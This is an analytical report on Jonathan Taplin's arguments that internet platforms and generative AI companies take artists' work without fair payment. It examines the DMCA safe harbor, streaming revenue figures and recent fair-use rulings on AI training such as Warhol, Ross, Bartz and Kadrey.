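# Jonathan Taplin on generative AI, copyright and the rights of artists

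## Taplin's earlier campaign against the internet platforms

Jonathan Taplin (born 1947) is an American writer and former film producer who argues that technology companies grow rich on the work of musicians, writers and filmmakers while paying them little. In the 2010s he made this case against Google, Facebook and Amazon, and especially against Google's YouTube. Since 2023 he has also made it against companies that build artificial intelligence from copied songs, books and films. This report starts with the earlier dispute because there has been time for evidence to accumulate.

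Taplin started as a part-time tour manager in 1965 and went to work full-time in 1969 for The Band, the rock group that also backed Bob Dylan. He later produced Martin Scorsese's films *Mean Streets* and *The Last Waltz*. In 1996 he co-founded Intertainer, an early video-on-demand company. According to a 2017 profile and interview in ProMarket, it folded after Sony, one of its shareholders, joined three other entertainment companies in a rival service. These companies were powerful, established copyright owners rather than internet platforms. Intertainer brought an antitrust suit and settled out of court.

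From 2010 Taplin directed the Annenberg Innovation Lab at the University of Southern California, where he took up the issue of online piracy. In January 2013 the lab began ranking the advertising networks that supported major pirate sites. Its researchers took the sites with the most removal requests from Google's Transparency Report, then used software to identify the network behind each ad, according to USC Annenberg's *LA Times features Innovation Lab report linking Google, Yahoo to piracy websites*. Google and Yahoo both ranked in the top ten. Google called the conclusion "mistaken," The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Advertising with the pirates* (2013) reported. That July the White House announced an agreement with Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL to keep advertising off such sites, and several newspapers linked it to the lab's work, according to USC Annenberg's *Innovation Lab Ad Transparency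 Report linked to top ad networks' move*. Taplin then turned his attention to the law.

### Copyright, fair use and the safe harbor

Copyright gives the maker of an original work the exclusive right to copy, sell, perform and adapt it. In the United States, this right generally lasts until seventy years after the maker's death. It covers the particular words, notes or images, but not ideas or styles. Artists often sell their copyrights, so the owner, called the rights holder, is often a label, publisher or studio rather than the artist. Recorded music has two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording, and their owners receive money through separate channels.

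Taplin's favorite example is Levon Helm, The Band's drummer, who was far more a performer than a songwriter. In 1969 this didn't look like a disadvantage. Songwriters shared 22 cents on each copy of an eleven-track LP, while performers could get as much as $2.50, as Taplin recalls in *Napster, Spotify and the Fall of the 'Middle-Class Musician'*, an extract from his 2017 book. Then the file-sharing service Napster arrived, and the band members' royalties fell from around $100,000 a year to almost nothing. Songwriters still collected money whenever a bar, a film or another act used a song. Performers had no comparable income, and American radio stations paid them nothing. Helm, ill with throat cancer, put on concerts in his barn to cover his medical bills. By Taplin's own account, then, the internet did only part of the damage, and the rest came from the way contracts and statutes had divided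 music income decades earlier.

US law allows some copying without permission under the doctrine of fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" use, which adds new meaning or serves a new purpose, is more likely to qualify. Courts have no formula for combining the factors. Taplin dislikes this vagueness and has proposed a flat 30-second limit.

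Fair use is also the main legal question about training an AI model. A developer first copies very large collections of text, sound or images. Software then has the model predict part of each work, such as the next word, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can produce new material of the same kinds. The finished model contains those numbers, not a library of files, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from the works.

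YouTube relied mostly on a different rule, the safe harbor that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created in section 512 of the copyright statute. It shields online services from damages when their users upload infringing material. To qualify, a service that hosts uploads must remove a work promptly once the owner sends a valid notice, and must have a policy for expelling repeat infringers. It must also act on specific infringements it knows about, but it doesn't have to search for them. A user who thinks a notice is mistaken can send a counter-notice, and the service may then restore the material unless the owner sues. The safe harbor covers only material that users store, so a company that itself copies works for training needs another defense.

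### "Do You Love Music? Silicon Valley Doesn't"

Taplin published his op-ed under that title in *The New York Times* on May 20, 2016, a week after he sat on a panel at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Public Roundtable* (2016). Irving Azoff, who managed Christina Aguilera and Van Halen, made a similar complaint that month, accusing YouTube of paying artists a "pittance," as Fortune (2016) reported.

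Taplin argued that YouTube sells advertising whether or not the songs its users upload are licensed. His example was a search for *Mean Streets* or the music from *The Last Waltz*, which might turn up licensed versions or stolen ones. "The company sells ads and cashes in either way," he wrote, in a passage that appears in HITS Daily Double's *YouTube Nailed for "Legalized Piracy," Microscopic Payouts*. A copyright owner can watch the internet and send notices, but a notice removes only one copy, and another user can upload the song again the next day. Participants at the roundtable called this the whack-a-mole problem.

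Beyond the nuisance, the complaint is about bargaining power. A seller normally has leverage because it can withhold the goods. A label that refuses the terms of a subscription service such as Spotify can keep its music off that service. But if it refuses YouTube's terms, its music will probably stay up in users' copies, and the label must spend money chasing them. YouTube therefore loses little when a label refuses, so it can offer the label little.

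Google's Content ID system compares uploads with a library of reference recordings and lets participating owners block a match or take a share of the advertising money. Taplin argued that Google could use such fingerprinting to remove illegal copies but instead left creators to choose between very low royalties and the pirates. He called the arrangement "more of a protection racket benefiting Google," as quoted in RAIN News' *More talk of YouTube racketeering*.

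In the extract posted by Currier (2016) in *Do You Love Music?*, Taplin wrote that any site making "a minimal effort" to address notices is immune. That understates the conditions, though courts have read some of them narrowly. In 2012 a federal appeals court held, in Viacom's suit against YouTube, that a site does not lose its immunity through general awareness of infringement. Taplin's confidence in fingerprinting looks misplaced. Universal's music-publishing arm estimated that Content ID missed more than 40 percent of the uses of its compositions, which suggests that Google could not have removed all infringing material from YouTube even if it had wanted to.

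On the claim that creators got nothing, Google's copyright counsel, Katherine Oyama, gave two figures at a panel in June 2016, according to notes by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2016). She said that owners left up 90 percent of the matches that Content ID found, and that half of YouTube's music revenue came from users' uploads. Owners were plainly making money from material that Taplin described as a total loss. But the figures cannot settle the bargaining question, because an owner with no good alternative would also leave the video up and take a share of the revenue. Many artists never had that choice. In *2nd Round Comments to the U.S. Copyright Office for Section 512 Study*, the composer Maria Schneider (2017) objected that YouTube kept the vast majority of copyright owners out of Content ID.

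### *Move Fast and Break Things*

Taplin's next book, published in April 2017, widened his criticism from one rule to the structure of the economy. He argued that Google and Facebook had become monopolies and that Amazon had become a monopsony in books, meaning a buyer dominant enough to push down its suppliers' prices. He told ProMarket that Google had 88 percent of search advertising, Amazon had 74 percent of e-books, and Facebook and the services it owned had over 70 percent of mobile social media. Such firms collect what economists call rent, which is income from controlling a scarce asset rather than from making something. Taplin said the asset was user data, and that other people's work attracted the users. In a December 2016 op-ed, excerpted in The Trichordist's *NY Times Op-Ed Blasts Political Favoritism in Antitrust Enforcement* (2016), he had already called Google and Facebook "free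 riders" on content made by others.

Taplin blamed this on policymakers who had exempted internet companies from the ordinary rules on tax, antitrust and intellectual property, and on a libertarian creed he associated with the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote that "competition is for losers." He did not think technology had made it inevitable. His proposed remedies included regulating Google as a natural monopoly, like a telephone company, and, as he told Princeton Alumni Weekly, forming cooperatives so artists could bargain with the platforms. By the time the book appeared, he was also willing to see the companies broken up.

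The central claim was that money had moved. "The money got reallocated," Taplin told an audience that April, from the people making content to the people who own the platforms, according to HuffPost's *Moving Fast And Breaking The Creative Class*. The book's main figures, as quoted in a bookseller's review, Porchlight Books' *Move Fast and Break Things*, are these:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
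| US recorded-music revenue | $19.8 billion (2000) | $7.2 billion |
| US newspaper advertising | $65.8 billion (2000) | $23.6 billion (2014) |
| Google's revenue | $1.5 billion (2003) | $74.5 billion (2015) |

The two declines add up to about $55 billion a year, close to the $50 billion a year that Pan Macmillan advertised in *Move Fast and Break Things*. More than three-quarters of the total is newspaper advertising, where "reallocation" is at least partly fair because advertisers did shift their budgets to Google and Facebook (classified ads also went to free listing sites). The word fits music poorly, because the lost revenue had come from people buying CDs, and when they stopped, they kept most of that money. The timing doesn't fit well either, since Napster had gutted The Band's royalties by about 2000 and YouTube did not open until 2005.

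In his most quoted comparison, Taplin said that a song with a million iTunes downloads would earn $900,000, while one with a million YouTube views would earn $900. But someone who buys a download can play it for years, whereas a view is a single play. By his figures, a download earns as much as a thousand views. Few people play a song a thousand times, so downloads do earn more for the same amount of listening, but far less than a thousand times more. The musician also doesn't receive the full $900,000. That is what remains after Apple takes 30 percent of the $1.29 price of each download, and the record company takes its share before the musician is paid.

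In the op-ed, Taplin wrote that vinyl sales in 2015 had earned creators more than the streams on "YouTube and its competitors." The book narrows this to YouTube and its *ad-supported* competitors. Without that qualifier the claim is wrong, since paid subscriptions alone brought in far more than vinyl.

### What the revenue figures can and cannot show

US recorded-music revenue peaked at about $14.6 billion in 1999, according to the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade body. (Taplin's $19.8 billion for 2000 appears to be the RIAA's figure for that year restated in mid-2010s dollars.) Revenue then fell by roughly half. The RIAA reported that 2014 was the fifth flat year in a row, with revenue of about $7 billion, though streaming rose 29 percent to nearly $2 billion. Revenue soon began to grow, almost entirely because of paid streaming, and reached $17.7 billion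 in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, that is about two-thirds of the 1999 peak. Even so, the media scholar David Hesmondhalgh calls it "universally recognised" that legal streaming ended the industry's crisis, at least for the time being.

Taplin's book therefore came out just as revenue was starting to recover, and the recovery happened with the safe harbor still in place. This is evidence against any suggestion that the 1998 law had doomed the business, but it is weaker evidence against his bargaining argument, because the growth came mainly from services that cannot operate without licenses.

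These totals measure what listeners and advertisers spend, before streaming services and labels take their shares, so they don't show what musicians earn. An artist's portion depends on a private contract, and the division among artists is very unequal. Taplin wrote that 1 percent of the content generated 80 percent of music revenue. Total revenue could pass its old peak while a drummer in Helm's position earned less than Helm did in 1985. The opposing side's figures don't measure earnings either. In 2020 Tushnet told the Senate that 60,000 Americans now gave "musician" as their main occupation and that the number of independent musicians had grown by 45 percent between 2005 and 2014.

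### The case for the safe harbor

Tushnet, by then at Harvard, defended section 512 before the Senate. Her written testimony, *Statement of Professor Rebecca Tushnet* (2020), began with a site very different from YouTube, run by the Organization for Transformative Works, a nonprofit she works with. The site hosts stories and other works by fans. The organization had no paid employees and a budget under $400,000, and its site had more than four million works and 1.12 billion page views a month. It received less than one copyright notice a month, and most of those notices were invalid.

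Tushnet argued that most services relying on the safe harbor are more like this one than like YouTube. Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, received claims against only 215 projects in 2015 and disabled 78 of them. Such sites could not survive if they had to filter every upload. Google spent more than $60 million developing Content ID, and one medium-sized service paid $10,000 to $12,000 a month for an outside vendor's filter. Filters also make mistakes that a small creator can struggle to reverse. Content ID once matched a recording of a purring cat to music owned by EMI, and no such system can judge whether a clip in a review is fair use. Tushnet warned that if Congress rewrote the law to punish Google and Facebook, only those two companies and the pirates would be left.

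This argument is awkward for Taplin because his larger complaint is about concentration, and a rule expensive enough to discipline YouTube could protect it from competitors. Legislators can try to avoid this, as the European Union did by exempting nonprofits from its filtering and licensing rules and giving small startups a few years' grace, though Tushnet doubted that the grace period would help companies that grow quickly.

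Tushnet's testimony is weaker on the service Taplin was complaining about. Thousands of sites receive hardly any notices, but that is little comfort to a musician whose songs keep reappearing on the biggest one. According to the University of Akron, a lawyer for visual journalists told the same Senate subcommittee that the system put an "insurmountable" burden on photographers. The copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg testified that section 512 had not worked as intended, largely because of the enormous growth in postings. In May 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress intended had tilted against rights holders, but it did not recommend wholesale change. Taplin was speaking for individual creators and Tushnet for smaller online services. At the 2016 roundtable Keith Kupferschmid, who ran the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, had said that notice-and-takedown worked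 worst for these two groups.

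## His argument that AI companies take artists' work without consent or payment

Taplin turned his complaint on AI in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On March 13, *The Washington Post* ran *To protect human artistry from AI, new safeguards might be essential* (2023), an op-ed he wrote with the musician and producer T Bone Burnett. In a reply for the think tank CEPR (2023), the economist Dean Baker wrote that they feared AI programs would roam the web freely, taking copyrighted material and reusing it without paying the people who made it. Baker rejected their remedy but called the worry "very realistic."

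They cited file sharing as a precedent, saying it had already cut sales of recorded music almost in half. By 2023 that was roughly true only after adjusting for inflation, and licensed streaming had brought back much of the lost revenue, so the precedent also includes a slow recovery.

Burnett and Taplin wrote that any reasonable reading of existing copyright law "ought to protect against abuses," but that it doesn't always happen. They pointed to a case then before the Supreme Court about Andy Warhol's unauthorized use of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. In case the courts fell short, they called for new laws to safeguard "the human core of creative artistry." Two months later the Court ruled for Goldsmith on the fairly narrow ground that licensing Warhol's image to a magazine served much the same purpose as licensing hers.

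### *The End of Reality* and the 2023 interviews

Taplin's next book, *The End of Reality*, came out in September 2023, and AI is one of its targets. It attacks four technology billionaires, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen, for promoting a future of cryptocurrency, virtual reality, Mars colonies and very long lives. An excerpt in *Vanity Fair* discusses AI at length but doesn't mention copyright. In it, Taplin worries that machines will do most of the work while people sit at home on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. He draws on the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who considered the freedom to do meaningful work part of a good life. On this view, a basic income would not compensate people, presumably including musicians, for losing their work.

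In a summary of *The End of Reality* for the Next Big Idea Club, Taplin says he is sure that no chatbot will ever produce work on the level of Shakespeare or Dylan. He argues that their genius rests on originality, while AI operates on the theory that every possible original idea is already in the data it has taken from the internet. He concludes that using AI to make culture can lead only to "mass mediocrity." This account of the technology is wrong, because a model doesn't look up stored ideas and can produce combinations that appear nowhere in its training data. But it probably explains why he believes, according to The Ankler's October 2023 podcast *A Culture of Dystopia and Nihilism*, that artists will survive AI better than other professions.

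Taplin doesn't quite explain why artists need protecting if AI produces only mediocrity. One answer is that most working musicians, unlike Dylan, live on demos, commercials and background music. Clients for that work want something good enough, quickly, so even mediocre AI music can do these musicians a lot of damage.

Taplin discusses payment for training in only one sentence of the summary, where he praises the 10,000 people who signed a letter from the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, asking AI companies to pay when their systems train on books. He also writes that the solution does not necessarily lie in new regulation of AI, six months after he had called for such regulation in the *Post*. He seems to have been unsure whether government could regulate AI effectively. He told the journalist Robert Scheer that month, in ScheerPost's *The Four Billionaires Who Want to Control the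 Universe* (2023), that Congress was so gridlocked that states such as California might have to set their own rules. He also compared AI researchers to Robert Oppenheimer, who began to doubt his work on the atomic bomb only after it had been dropped on Hiroshima.

Taplin does not oppose AI as such. He told the podcaster Matthew Sheffield, in *As libertarianism has radicalized*, that AI reads mammograms better than people do and that hospitals should use it. He also said that the safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act made the platforms unlike any other business. His example was libel. Fox News's parent company had to pay a voting-machine maker nearly $800 million, he said, while Facebook and Twitter paid nothing for spreading the same falsehoods. This confuses two laws. The 1998 act deals with copyright, and the shield against libel suits is section 230 of the Communications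 Decency Act of 1996, which he had named correctly to Scheer. Neither law protects a company that does its own copying, so Taplin's case against AI companies cannot rely on his favorite explanation of how the platforms escaped liability.

### From lost royalties to a "garbage culture"

Taplin's emphasis then moved from income to culture. Publishers Weekly's *AI Threatens Creators' Livelihoods, Experts Say* reports on a panel in Washington after the book, at a forum hosted by the Association of American Publishers and the Copyright Alliance. He said that by the end of that year people would be uploading 300,000 tracks a day to Spotify. He thought 99.5 percent of them would fail the "who cares test," and that AI had made "maybe 30 to 40 percent." The 300,000 figure looks far too high, since the data firm Luminate counted about 99,000 new tracks a day across all services in 2024. The AI share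 was a good guess, as Duke University's *AI Music is Singing Like a Canary in a Coal Mine* (2026) cites 34 percent at the streaming service Deezer.

Taplin said the same was happening to books. Amazon carried thousands of what the publishing commentator Jane Friedman calls "garbage books," including derivative ones that go on sale before the book they imitate. In 2023, Friedman had found several on Amazon with her own name on the cover. "If we don't fight, it's not just money," Taplin said. "It's the culture itself." He added that he used Perplexity, an AI search engine, for research but would never use AI to write. The publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* sued Perplexity itself for copyright infringement in 2024.

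Jennifer Schott, a Nashville songwriter, stated the economic complaint most clearly that day. She said AI ingests what she writes and makes a new song from it, which her own song then has to compete with. She also uses AI herself, to make demo vocals that imitate well-known singers when she pitches a song. Nashville songwriters have traditionally hired session singers for demos.

In 2026 Taplin published an essay in *Rolling Stone*, "Who Killed the Counterculture?" According to Scheer, Taplin quotes the critic Greil Marcus as saying that today's counterculture is on the right, and argues that somebody has bought off the old rebellion in music and literature. Taplin developed the idea in March of that year in ScheerPost's *Techno‑Authoritarianism, Counterculture, and the Crisis of American Power*. ScheerPost calls its text a "hybrid transcript," so some of the wording may be an editor's. Taplin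 said that artists push the other way whenever American politics turns reactionary. He named Thoreau against the Mexican-American War, Mark Twain against imperialism, Woody Guthrie against fascism and Dylan for civil rights, and asked where their successors were.

Taplin argues that technology companies destroyed the living artists used to make from their work, so artists turned to advertising, and advertisers avoid controversy. He said that in the 1960s Dylan would have thrown him out of the room for suggesting a commercial, and that Snoop Dogg, once a voice of rebellion, now gets 80 to 90 percent of his income from endorsements. Taplin sees AI as the next stage of the same process. He said a handful of companies have ingested every film, song and photograph and the artists get nothing, while machine-made music floods Spotify and fake videos of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt circulate.

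### The argument in five premises

Taplin has made these claims in different places over three years. As a single argument they run like this:

1. AI models that write, compose and make pictures need huge amounts of human work to train on.
2. The companies took that work without the consent of the people who made it, and without paying them.
3. The gains go to a few very large firms.
4. What the models produce competes with the people whose work went into them.
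5. Artists who cannot live from their work lose their independence, and the country loses its critics.

The models need human work, and hardly anybody in the industry would deny it. But this gives artists less leverage than it seems to, because a music model needs a great many recordings but no particular one. Without any of The Band's recordings, the model would come out almost the same, so a single artist's work is worth almost nothing to the company.

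Taplin's claim about consent has three parts, which he tends to make without separating them. The factual part is that developers copied enormous numbers of works without asking. Whether they should have asked is a moral question, and whether they had to is a legal one that is still in dispute. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counted more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies, most of which depend on fair use. If a court found the copying lawful, Taplin could still call it unfair, but he would need a reason that doesn't depend on the law, and he mostly relies on readers to feel that taking is wrong.

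Taplin also overstates the facts. He has no evidence that the companies have every film ever made, and his claim that they paid "nothing" was out of date by March 2026. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over books, or about $3,100 a title, according to Veltman (2026) in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*. The settlement is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the dispute was about pirated copies that the company had kept in a library, and the money was not a fee for training.

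The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid* (2026) points out that studios, not directors, generally own films. Nolan, president of the Directors Guild of America, said in November 2026 that the guild was focused on "holding the studios to account for protecting their copyrights." A studio that licensed its whole library to an AI company would meet the legal requirement for consent without asking any directors. Taplin talks about artists throughout, but for a drummer like Levon Helm, the right to refuse would usually belong to the label.

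Taplin objects on moral grounds to a few companies controlling AI, but his evidence that they do is thin. He told Scheer that Musk, Zuckerberg, Microsoft and OpenAI control 85 percent of AI. I'm not aware of any measure that would give that result, and the list leaves out Google and Anthropic, two of the largest developers. He also hasn't addressed open models, which anyone can download and run. When Sheffield raised them in 2023 as a possible check on the oligarchs, Taplin went on to talk about election disinformation.

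Competition is the most important premise, and the evidence for it has grown since 2023. TIME's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (2026) reports that Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" in twelve months. It also describes scammers who put fake new songs under the names of lesser-known or inactive artists. Not all of that spam was AI-made, and uploading a song doesn't mean anyone will play it. Deezer's 34 percent figure refers to new uploads. The company reported in November 2025 that AI tracks drew only about 0.5 percent of its streams, and that up to 70 percent of those plays were fraudulent.

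Taplin also hasn't addressed the possibility that a company could license every recording it trained on, pay generously, and still release a model that fills Spotify with mediocre songs. Requiring consent and payment would do nothing to prevent this, except perhaps by making the songs more expensive to produce. If the real injury is a garbage culture, paying for training compensates some of the victims without improving the culture.

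The last premise, about independence, is a historical claim, and Taplin's own examples weaken it. Thoreau made pencils and surveyed land for a living, and Guthrie was poor for most of his life, so neither needed royalties to dissent. Dylan had plenty of royalties and still appeared in advertisements for Victoria's Secret in 2004, Chrysler in 2014 and IBM in 2015. In the IBM advertisement, the company's Watson software tells him it has read all his lyrics. Snoop Dogg was rich long before generative AI existed. It is still reasonable to make the more modest claim that when fewer people can make a living from music, fewer will give their lives to it, and more of those who do will need a sponsor.

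### Are AI companies repeating what the platforms did?

AI companies' use of artists' work resembles YouTube's, but it differs in two ways. YouTube hosted copies that its users had uploaded and relied on the safe harbor, while an AI company chooses and copies the works itself and relies on fair use. Taplin has a stronger case for blaming AI companies than he had for blaming YouTube in 2016, because YouTube could say that someone else had uploaded the song.

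Taplin's case for harm is weaker against generative AI than against YouTube. Someone who finds *The Last Waltz* on YouTube has the film and may never buy it, but someone who asks a music model for a country-rock song usually gets a song that didn't exist before. Copyright doesn't cover style, so Taplin has to show that people are listening to the new song instead of the old ones, and can't simply point to a lost sale of a particular work.

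Annemarie Bridy pressed the differences at a 2025 conference, in a discussion published as Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues (2025), in *What's Past is Prologue*. Bridy is senior copyright counsel at Google and works on its generative AI litigation. She was talking about file sharing, which is the comparison Burnett and Taplin had made, and gave three reasons for rejecting it:

- File sharing had no serious claim to be transformative, while generative AI is highly transformative in its use of copyrighted works, so the case for fair use is strong.
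- File sharing only moved existing works around. Generative AI gives artists tools for making new ones.
- File sharing was an application with one narrow use, while AI is a general-purpose technology that will support many thousands of applications.

Her employer is arguing the first point in court. That point may be right, but it can't settle whether the companies *ought* to pay. The third is true but doesn't help her much, since companies can still owe money to the people who supplied the material for a technology with many uses. Her second reason is the serious one. A May 2025 commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank, made a similar case, arguing that AI could make human creators far more productive, even if it may seem that "we have seen this movie before." Schott's demo vocals are a small example of that gain in productivity.

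Yet the new songs are exactly what worries musicians. Bobby Rosenbloum, a lawyer on Bridy's panel who represents streaming services, observed that earlier inventions such as the videocassette and the download threatened a way of distributing content, while AI threatens the content itself. He and Howie Singer, a former Warner Music executive who advises the record labels' trade body on AI, then explained how a machine-made song can take money from a musician without copying a note. Most streaming services divide a pool of money according to plays:

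*artist's payment = pool × (artist's plays ÷ all plays)*

Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play 200 million songs. An artist with one million plays earns $5,000. If AI tracks grow to a tenth of all plays, and the pool and the artist's own plays stay the same, the payment falls to $4,500, whether or not the AI tracks sound like the artist's. This couldn't happen with CDs, because the sale of one artist's CD didn't reduce what another artist earned per CD. Singer added that services recommend songs by their musical characteristics, which AI is good at imitating.

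At Deezer's 0.5 percent, the same artist would lose $25, so for now this is mostly a forecast. Gary Greenstein, another lawyer on the panel, noted that a shrewd label can also insist on a contract that excludes AI tracks from "all plays." Someone would then have to decide how much use of AI makes a song an AI track, and labels whose own artists use the tools may not want a strict definition.

I think Taplin's best reply to Bridy is about bargaining. A songwriter facing an AI company is in much the same position as a label that tried to refuse YouTube in 2016. The AI company already has the song and has trained on it, and can offer to negotiate afterwards. This argument holds even if the model is transformative or produces something new. If anything, the songwriter is worse off, because a takedown notice could at least remove one copy from YouTube, while nobody has a reliable way to remove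 a song from a trained model.

The reply has a limit because a statute protected YouTube, while the AI companies have only a defense that they must win in court. If they lose, copyright owners can sue for damages and perhaps block the use altogether, which is more leverage than the labels ever had over YouTube. The courts may take a while to decide. Bill Rosenblatt, who moderated the panel, calculated that eleven years passed between Napster's launch and the court order that shut down LimeWire, the last of the big file-sharing services, and that the law took even longer to settle for every other new music technology he looked at.

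## Whether training on copyrighted work is fair use

Taplin (2017) gave his view of fair use in *The tech industry is eroding copyright law. Here's how to stop it*, a *Los Angeles Times* op-ed published on May 10, six years before he wrote about AI. He said the law made it "crystal clear" that nobody can copy a whole work and still claim fair use. He also wanted the Copyright Office to limit audio and video clips to 30 seconds and to allow them only for a transformative or interpretive purpose.

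Courts had rejected Taplin's view of whole works long before his op-ed. That view would settle the question against the AI companies, because training copies entire books and recordings. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that people could tape complete television programs at home to watch later. A closer precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*, from 2015. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books in full, mostly without asking the authors, to build a search index. Someone who searched for a phrase saw which books contained it, plus a few snippets of about an eighth of a page each. Google blocked parts of every book so that nobody could piece together a whole copy. The federal appeals court in New York ruled that this was fair use because the search needed complete copies to work, it gave the public information about the books, and the snippets didn't replace reading them. The Supreme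 Court declined to hear the authors' appeal a year before Taplin's op-ed.

The 30-second limit would have been hard to adopt and easy to evade. Congress wrote fair use into the statute, so the Copyright Office could not have changed it alone. A reply in the Los Angeles Times (2017) defended the doctrine's flexibility as its strength, citing examples such as a documentary about how 1990s films and television portrayed gay people. Some music models already train on short segments. Meta trained MusicGen on 30-second pieces cut at random from full tracks, so a court would have had to decide whether the limit applied to each piece or to all of them together. The limit would also not help novelists or photographers. Taplin's second condition, that the use be transformative, brings back the vague question he was trying to avoid.

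### What *Warhol* changed

Since 1994, courts had asked whether a copier added "new expression, meaning, or message," and some had come to treat a new meaning as almost enough to establish fair use. The Supreme Court corrected those courts in May 2023 in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a case Taplin and Burnett had been watching. In 1984, *Vanity Fair* had paid Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her photograph of Prince as a reference one time. The artist, Andy Warhol, made sixteen pictures from it. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to print a different one of these pictures, and paid Goldsmith nothing.

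The justices held, by seven votes to two, that a new meaning or style does not by itself make a use transformative. A court must consider how far the purpose of the particular use differs from the original's, and weigh that difference against the use's commercial character. A copier who sells something for the same purpose as the original needs a further justification, such as a parodist's need to evoke the song being mocked.

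This leaves open what counts as "the use" in AI. If it is the training, extracting statistical patterns from a million novels is very different from reading one. If it is the finished product, a model that supplies background music to people who would otherwise license a track closely resembles Warhol's picture in the magazine. The Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI in New York, argued that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions that OpenAI cites. That is probably too strong for *Authors Guild v. Google*, which already relied on a difference in purpose and the lack of a substitute. But *Warhol* makes it harder for a company to win just by showing that its model produces something new.

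### *Ross*: training a direct competitor

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the company that did the training. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a search tool for lawyers that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Ross hired a contractor to write training material that matched legal questions with passages from opinions, and the material drew on the headnotes. A trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defense in February 2025. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, agreed with the judge on September 29, 2026.

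Ross's customers never saw the headnotes. They typed a question and got passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain. Ross argued that the copying was therefore only a step in training. The appeals court accepted that training was a step but said it led to a rival research service, and called the use "minimally transformative at best." If other courts follow this reasoning, a company can lose even when nothing it sells contains any of the plaintiff's work. That would help musicians whose recordings were used to train a model that generates music for sale.

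Generative AI companies can respond that Ross copied one competitor's product to replace it, while a chatbot has thousands of uses and no single rival. The Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California or New York, where most of the large suits are.

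Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, also objects to the ruling. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the court for protecting the headnotes at all. The group relies on the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't cover the words when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The doctrine may apply to a one-sentence summary of a legal rule, but it doesn't apply to a song or a novel, so this objection would not help a music company.

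### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*: two judges, two days apart

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in separate cases on whether training language models on books was fair use. Both developers won on that question, but the judges disagreed on almost all the issues that matter to Taplin.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was highly transformative and fair use. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, scanned them and discarded the originals, which Alsup allowed because each scan replaced a copy the company owned. But it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, even though Anthropic had trained on some of them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that the authors'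 claims over the pirated books would "proceed toward trial." Anthropic settled before trial, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

The authors had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users, and Alsup noted that the case would be different if they had. Even so, his ruling offers authors very little, because a developer can buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train on it, and the novelist earns only the royalty on that sale.

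*Kadrey v. Meta* came two days later. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had considered licensing books but downloaded them from pirate sites. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative. He treated the downloading as part of the training, whereas Alsup had judged the pirated library separately. He also considered how training could harm the market for the books.

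The first possible harm was that Llama might repeat the plaintiffs' books, but it could not produce more than about 50 words from any of them, even when an expert tried to make it. The second was that the plaintiffs had lost the fees Meta would have paid for permission. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because a copier owes a fee only if the copying isn't fair use. The remaining possibility was market dilution, since people could use the model to produce vast numbers of books that compete with the ones it learned from without copying them.

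Chhabria thought dilution would often be enough to defeat fair use, though he did not expect it to hurt all writers equally. Readers who want a famous author's new book will still buy it, but a flood of AI-generated mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Taplin has a similar fear for middle-class musicians.

Meta won because the authors who sued barely raised dilution and offered no evidence of it, while Meta's expert reported no effect on the authors' sales. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the ruling as "usually not fair use," with Meta winning "due to poor lawyering." Chhabria's discussion of dilution was not necessary to the result, so other judges, including those on his own court, are free to ignore it.

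Alsup had already rejected the idea, saying the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren doesn't let one person produce countless books in almost no time. Chhabria is clearly right about the facts, but it is harder to say whether the difference matters under copyright law.

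### Does competition without copying count?

In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office said that some training would be fair use and some would not. Training for research or analysis would usually qualify. Commercial use of vast numbers of works to make competing material would go beyond what courts had allowed, especially when the developer obtained the works illegally. The office accepted dilution as a form of market harm but conceded that this was "uncharted territory."

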